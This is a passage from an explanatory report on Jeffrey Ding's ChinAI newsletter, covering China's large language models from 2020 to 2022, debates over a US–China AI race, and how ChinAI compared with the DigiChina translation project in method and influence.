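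Ding was harder on at least one of the state's laboratories. In issue 73 he doubted that BAAI, the institute behind the Beijing AI Principles, added much to technical research. Apart from the dataset that turned out to be largely Megvii's work, he questioned its plan for ten joint laboratories with industry. Megvii and JD.com had already signed up, and he asked why the companies wouldn't simply work with a university. BAAI also planned to give 300 scholars about $71,000 a year each.

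Ding was more impressed by Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, because it gave researchers the computing power they lacked. Its CloudBrain cluster could perform 100 quadrillion calculations per second (100 petaflops) on a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and other Chinese chips. The lab hoped to build a machine ten times as powerful the following year and to let universities and small companies train models on it. Still, Ding thought people made too much of such totals. A single supercomputer can do things that a group of distant machines can't, because its chips exchange data with little delay. CloudBrain seemed to be such a group, with links to clusters in Guangzhou and Hefei.

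The lab also wanted to replace American software and had built a code-hosting site in case the United States cut off access to GitHub. The anonymous contributor who attended the conference expected little from the site, because programmers want to use the one their collaborators already use.

### Large models in 2021 and 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3, the language model that set off the race to build larger models, in May 2020. Within a year, Chinese laboratories were releasing large models of their own. BAAI unveiled WuDao 1.0, a family of four models, in March 2021. More than 100 scientists from several universities and institutes contributed to it, according to Synced (2021).

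PanGu-α followed in April, and Ding devoted issue 141, *The PanGu Origin Story*, to a Zhihu thread about it. Peng Cheng Lab led the joint team behind the model, according to the lab's *PanGu-α Introduction*, though the model is usually described as Huawei's. The team trained it on the lab's second CloudBrain system, using 2,048 Huawei processors and Huawei's framework. This supported Ding's judgment in issue 73 that the lab's computing power was worth watching.

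PanGu had about 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Clark (2021), in the newsletter *Import AI*, reported that PanGu did extremely well on Chinese-language tests but had trained on far fewer tokens, or fragments of text, than GPT-3. Ding and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia, later gave figures in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023). They found that the PanGu team had stopped training its largest model after 40 billion tokens, having used only about a fifth of the computation that went into GPT-3.

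WuDao 2.0, which BAAI announced in the summer of 2021, misled foreign readers more badly. English-language reports presented it as one model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. In fact it was a collection of separate models for language, images and other tasks, and BAAI published no paper that clearly described the 1.75 trillion parameter model. The parameter count also needs careful interpretation because BAAI reached a trillion parameters with a technique called mixture of experts, as Tsinghua University explained in its account of the project. Such a model uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text, so its total can grow much faster than the computation it needs.

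Ding also followed the infrastructure behind these models. Issue 173 was about LUGE, a set of Chinese-language datasets and tests that Baidu had launched in 2020 with two professional societies. Baidu had promised more than 100 datasets within three years, but Ding counted 36 in 2022, with about a year left. He asked how effective the project had been and whether Baidu might shape the tests to suit itself. But researchers were using LUGE. Universities and research institutes made 57 percent of the submissions, and downloads more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2021.

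Issue 159 covered a white paper on computing power, almost certainly CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (September 2021). CAICT put China's total at 135 exaflops, or 135 billion billion calculations per second. For general-purpose computing, it counted only servers, not personal computers or phones. Ding's warning about CloudBrain applies even more strongly to a national total, because nobody can train one model on all of a country's servers.

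### How far behind were the models?

Ding and Xiao studied 26 large models that Chinese laboratories had released between 2020 and 2022. They concluded that the best were "not far behind" Western ones, citing the models' size and their scores on shared tests. Their tone was noticeably more generous than Ding's in 2019.

The models' size was weaker evidence than their test scores. They note in their paper that DeepMind's Chinchilla model had shown in 2022 that more training data could matter as much as more parameters, and WuDao 2.0 is a reason not to judge models by parameter count at all. The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests, in July 2021. But many of the 26 models were trained only on Chinese text and tested only in Chinese, which made them hard to compare with Western models.

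Training computation gives a rough idea of the delay. Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, slightly exceeded GPT-3's training computation in October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Other teams fell short of their plans. Alibaba, for example, meant to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35. The laboratories still depended on American hardware, and they explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips for only three of the 26 projects.

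By 2023 Ding had also changed his mind about BAAI. He and Xiao called it perhaps the most prominent actor in advanced Chinese AI, and argued that state laboratories that pooled money, talent and computing power might be better for developing large models than ordinary research grants. In April 2022, however, readers had found more than ten plagiarised sections in BAAI's review of large models, a 200-page paper with nearly a hundred co-authors.

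### Microsoft in Beijing, and the quarrel over the race

Ding's case against the arms race rested more on the difficulty of saying which companies and researchers were Chinese than on Chinese weakness. His favourite example was Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. He translated Wang (2016), a long history of the laboratory from the magazine *Renwu*, in *The Whampoa Academy of China’s Internet*. The title compares the laboratory to the military school that trained many of China's leading officers in the 1920s.

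Bill Gates committed $80 million to the laboratory, which opened in November 1998 with six members under Kai-Fu Lee, a speech recognition researcher. Lee persuaded Chinese scientists with comfortable careers in America to return to China. Alumni became presidents of Baidu and Xiaomi and founded Alibaba's cloud business, and more than 500 worked at large Chinese technology companies. Microsoft benefited too. Zhou Ming left a teaching post at Tsinghua to join the laboratory at its start and was still working for Microsoft 20 years later.

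Ownership was just as mixed. Ding noted in his 2018 report that the South African company Naspers held a third of Tencent and Yahoo held 15 percent of Alibaba. His 2023 sample of Chinese models even includes one that Microsoft Research Asia built with Peking University.

All this makes it hard to score countries against each other, but governments can still compete. Mixed supply chains can even intensify the contest, since a government can cut off a rival that depends on its chips. The language of a race also appeared in China. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who likened the development of large models to "an arms race in AI" and feared that OpenAI's refusal to offer GPT-3 in China could turn into a "technological blockade". On a recent panel that included Ding, broadcast by the Sinica Podcast, one speaker said "rivalry" was the right word because both sides believe it is. That is a serious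 problem for Ding's view, because governments that believe they are racing will act as if they are.

In issue 93, in May 2020, Ding published an essay on trajectories in US–China relations and on "discursive bandwagoning", in which people join a popular narrative and so strengthen it. Mark Cohen, a Berkeley specialist in Chinese intellectual property law and a former official at the US Patent and Trademark Office, replied in the next issue. He agreed with much of the essay and added evidence from his own field. In surveys, American businesses had rarely listed forced technology transfer among their main complaints until the Trump administration made it a priority. It then rose up the list and later fell back.

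But Cohen thought Ding had been too harsh, because many people who repeated alarming stories meant well and some of the stories were accurate, even if they were too broad. He also put part of the blame on China, whose secrecy and unreliable statistics had led foreigners to reject its data altogether and rely on anecdotes. Ding conceded that his essay had missed this important point.

Computing power illustrates Cohen's point, although he said he couldn't speak for AI. In 2026 China's industry ministry reported a national total of 1,882 exaflops. This was more than 6,000 times the Chinese computing power on the Top500 list of supercomputers, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). A national total and a list of individual machines measure different things, but an outsider can easily read such a gap as a sign of huge hidden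 capability.

### The thesis in hindsight

Ding's view mostly holds up as a description of 2018 to 2022. Chinese companies did depend on American chips and frameworks, and foreign reporters did exaggerate WuDao 2.0. His clearest misjudgment was of BAAI, which was at the centre of China's work on large models within two years.

He made fewer predictions. In 2018 he wrote that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all". That prediction held up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from mid-2025, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but still behind. It predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for at least a few more years, partly because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented.

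Chinese models found customers abroad more easily. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI issue 360, May 2026), Ding noted that Perplexity, a leading American AI start-up, let its subscribers use a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Perplexity had earlier offered a version of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, with the censorship trained out of it. This suggests that the best Chinese models were good enough to compete for American users, though it doesn't measure how far behind they were. Ding's 2018 index was a rough estimate of the position at the time, and he had not predicted that Chinese models would stay far behind.

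Ding now argues that what matters most is how widely a country uses AI, and that China has a "diffusion deficit". This idea was already in ChinAI in early 2022, when issue 172 recommended an article on misconceptions about the arms race that drew on his Stanford talk and proposed ways to spread AI through the American economy. In issue 360, he pointed out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies. A reader objected in the comments that he had not taken seriously the chance of massive improvement in a short time. Ding had briefly considered AI that speeds up its own development, but his main evidence that such AI would still spread slowly was an OpenAI experiment with three engineers, who for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop".

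## How did ChinAI differ from DigiChina, and who used it?

Journalists, investors and academics wrote many of the texts Ding used to support his arguments about Chinese AI. The translation project DigiChina had more of the Chinese state's laws, plans and speeches in English.

### From New America to Stanford

DigiChina began as an informal group of people at think tanks, consultancies and universities. The project's editor, Graham Webster, recalled in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that they wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people who couldn't read Chinese or didn't specialise in China. They then took the idea to New America, a Washington think tank. Webster had worked on unofficial US–China dialogues at Yale Law School from 2012 to 2017, according to CISAC's *Graham Webster*.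 Another founder, Rogier Creemers, taught at Leiden University in the Netherlands, and the university's Leiden Asia Centre became a partner.

DigiChina published its first work in July 2017, the month the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, and produced the first complete English translation of the plan that year. By mid-2018, 12 scholars from 10 organisations had contributed, according to DigiChina. In June 2018 the AI Initiative, a fund run by Harvard and MIT, gave the project $250,000. The fund complained that international discussions of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum", and argued that a productive conversation needed primary sources. Ding had started ChinAI for much the same reason.

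DigiChina began moving gradually to Stanford in 2019. On 6 June, New America (2019) announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with the Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance, which Stanford launched the same day. Webster went to Stanford that year. New America was still a partner when he gave his interview, apparently in 2020, since he did not yet know whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden would be the next president. By then the project had more than 40 contributors and had published more than 80 translations and analyses. DigiChina now lists only Stanford as its home. According to Webster's biography, it is based at CISAC, the centre where Ding held his two fellowships.

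### How the two projects worked

DigiChina mostly chose texts for the authority of whoever issued them. In early November 2018, for example, it translated the official account of a meeting at which Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo studied AI. Such accounts are hard to interpret without help, so DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) opened with the scholar Yiyi Lu's explanation of what these meetings are for. Experts lecture the leaders, but the meetings also send signals to lower officials and help build consensus.

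Ding was freer than DigiChina to choose texts whose arguments interested him. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, he told readers that he would give a full issue to any translation he thought particularly important, and he did so for Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence. Zhao was a philosopher with no say over AI policy, so his essay would have been an unusual choice for DigiChina.

DigiChina also got official documents to English readers faster. A government expert committee issued principles for "responsible AI" on 17 June 2019, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) came out the same day. Ding published at most one feature translation a week, so he could not have kept up with the regulators.

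Steady coverage also helped readers tell established regulatory terms from new ones. Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2018), in *DigiChina Digest*, reported on new security checks for online services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capacity". Almost the same phrase appeared nearly three years later in the draft rules on recommendation algorithms. A regular reader of DigiChina could recognise it as an established category in Chinese internet regulation, while someone who first saw it in 2021 might have thought the regulator had invented it for algorithms.

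DigiChina's contributors worked with the project's editors, while Ding had an outside editor for only some issues, so ChinAI sounded like one person. Ding asked readers to share the subscription link "if you think this stuff is cool", and in *ChinAI #73* he wrote that he was grateful for days when his neck pain did not "consume every waking moment". DigiChina was more formal, and its contributors gave their opinions in signed comments and essays.

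The two also had very different funding. DigiChina relied on foundations, and Webster said a Ford Foundation grant would "keep the lights on for two years". He hoped to raise more money for in-house editors and researchers. ChinAI's voluntary subscriptions could never have paid for a staff, but Ding did not have to persuade a foundation to renew them. Both arrangements lasted into 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* gathered specialists to discuss a speech by Xi in July, and Ding was still asking for voluntary subscriptions in *ChinAI #365*.

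### Tan Tieniu's lecture

One text appeared in both ChinAI and DigiChina. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL* dates the lecture to 26 October 2018. ChinAI published part of it in English within about a month. The translators then translated the rest, and DigiChina published the complete, edited version on 29 November.

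Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, told the legislators that AI had made great progress on specialised tasks such as recognising faces, but that general AI was still at its starting stage. He listed popular beliefs he considered mistaken, including that robots would rule the world within 30 years. He also criticised the boom in China, saying that local governments, companies and venture capital funds had "swarmed like bees" into AI after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that some organisations had exaggerated on purpose for "improper benefits".

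Tan's figures showed both strengths and weaknesses in China's position. China published more AI papers than any other country, but it ranked 34th on a measure of how often other researchers cited them. A count of high-quality papers from leading journals and conferences included 1,325 from the United States and 248 from China. China had 1,040 AI companies, second to America's 2,039. No Chinese company was in the top ten of a 2018 ranking of AI chip makers.

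Tan also cited a 2018 University of Oxford report, almost certainly *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, that put China's AI capabilities at roughly half those of the United States. Ding, a graduate student, had made this as a first rough estimate, but Tan presented it to China's legislators as fact, without Ding's warning about the numbers.

Tan's main advice was to invest in basic research and build an "independent and controllable" technology base. He cited the American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that depended on American parts. He wanted the army, government, industry and universities to work together on AI, as he believed they already did in the United States. He also wanted China to export cheap AI products to poorer countries in Asia, Africa and South America. He said China was behind on laws and risk management, and that this could seriously constrain the industry.

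This lecture is easy to quote selectively. Its passages on the army and exports fit an account of China as a confident rival, while those on citations, chips and hype fit Ding's view that foreigners overrated Chinese AI. The complete version was valuable because anyone could check a quotation against the rest, but ChinAI's subscribers saw part of the lecture sooner.

DigiChina's version also had short translators' notes. One corrected Tan, who had attributed a proposal about "electronic persons" to the European Commission when it came from the European Parliament. Another gave the original English name for a stage of AI development that Tan had taken from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and renamed. Without these notes, an English reader would probably have blamed the translators for both discrepancies.

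### The draft algorithm rules

DigiChina's method worked best on new regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China released its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021. DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) came out the same day, with comments from three specialists to accompany a full translation of the rules.

Helen Toner of CSET asked how the rules would work on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Letting users see and delete their labels would reveal only some of the data Douyin uses, since it also relies on which videos people watch and for how long. Toner doubted Douyin could display all this concisely. She thought users' only practical choice would be to switch off personalisation altogether, and she found it hard to imagine many people doing so.

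Creemers pointed out that the rules covered companies' algorithms but not the government's. This followed a wider trend in Chinese law, which was giving people more rights against companies but not strong rights against the state. He also noted that the largest fine for an ordinary violation was 30,000 yuan (about $4,600), a trivial sum for an internet giant. Ministries had been unable to impose larger fines for breaches of their own business rules since 1996, though he expected the limit to rise.

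Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, explained that the ban on unfair pricing targeted platforms that had used personal data to estimate how much each customer was willing to pay, and had charged more to repeat customers and people with expensive phones.

An ordinary reader could hardly have worked out the point about fines from the translation alone, because it required a specialist's knowledge of the history of Chinese administrative law. Few people had joined the Douban group that ChinAI featured that week, which fits Toner's doubts about the off switch.

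### Shared work and other translators

Ding had worked for DigiChina almost from the start of ChinAI. His *Translation* (2018), which Triolo edited and DigiChina published on 20 June that year, contains excerpts from a Chinese white paper on AI standards, including its section on safety, ethics and privacy. More than 30 academic and industry organisations had worked on the white paper. When New America announced the Harvard–MIT grant, it listed only three examples of DigiChina's work on AI, including this translation.

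Ding, Triolo and Samm Sacks argued in a companion essay, *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, that the Chinese government saw technical standards as a way to lead the international governance of AI. China had had little say in the rules of the global internet, and its officials did not want to repeat this with other technologies. Sacks was a cyber policy fellow at New America and became a senior editor of DigiChina.

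Several other English-language projects covered parts of the same ground:

- China Law Translate, founded by Jeremy Daum, the Yale specialist who had helped Ding with the social credit issue, translates Chinese laws and regulations on all subjects.
- CSET translated Chinese policy documents and added notes for readers who didn't know the political system. In a 2025 translation, CSET sent readers to DigiChina for Xi's 2018 study session.
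- ChinaTalk combined translations of Chinese articles on technology, business and political economy with a podcast, originally called ChinaEconTalk.
- CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) was a biweekly news digest from an American defence research organisation. The first issue, on 2 November, led with the drones at the Zhuhai Airshow, a subject far from ChinAI's usual interests.

Among projects like DigiChina, ChinAI gave an unusual amount of space to essays, magazine features and online arguments by people with no official role.

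### Who used ChinAI?

The best-documented use of a ChinAI translation is DigiChina's expanded translation of the Tan lecture. DigiChina credited ChinAI's earlier version in an editor's note and told readers how to subscribe to the newsletter.

Journalists used Ding's work too. The China Project called ChinAI "insightful" in 2019, when Ding had published 48 issues, and summarised the five lessons he had drawn from it. Ding had written that AI research benefited greatly from US–China collaboration, but The China Project thought this might soon be out of date because Washington was considering export controls and politicians were attacking Microsoft's research with a Chinese military university. Asia Times quoted the newsletter on Tencent's algorithms.

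Researchers and advocates concerned with the risks of AI also read the newsletter. *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with Ding for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast on AI alignment, references the newsletter.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) took testimony from Ding in 2019 and again in February 2023. His 2019 biography on the USCC site mentions more than 4,000 subscribers and lists outlets that had cited his work, including the *Washington Post* and Bloomberg News, but it does not separate citations of the newsletter from citations of his Oxford report. USCC's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023), from the second hearing, lists "the field's leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists" among the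 subscribers. This is weak evidence about who read the newsletter, because witnesses often supply their own biographies and subscribers may not open the emails.

There is no comparable evidence that ChinAI changed a decision. None of these journalists, interviewers or officials described a law, a budget or a company's plan that would have been different without one of its translations. The USCC evidently valued Ding's expertise, but he had also shown that expertise in his report and academic work, and an invitation to testify doesn't show that policy changed. Tan's lecture almost certainly brought one of Ding's findings to lawmakers in Beijing, but that finding came from the Oxford report.
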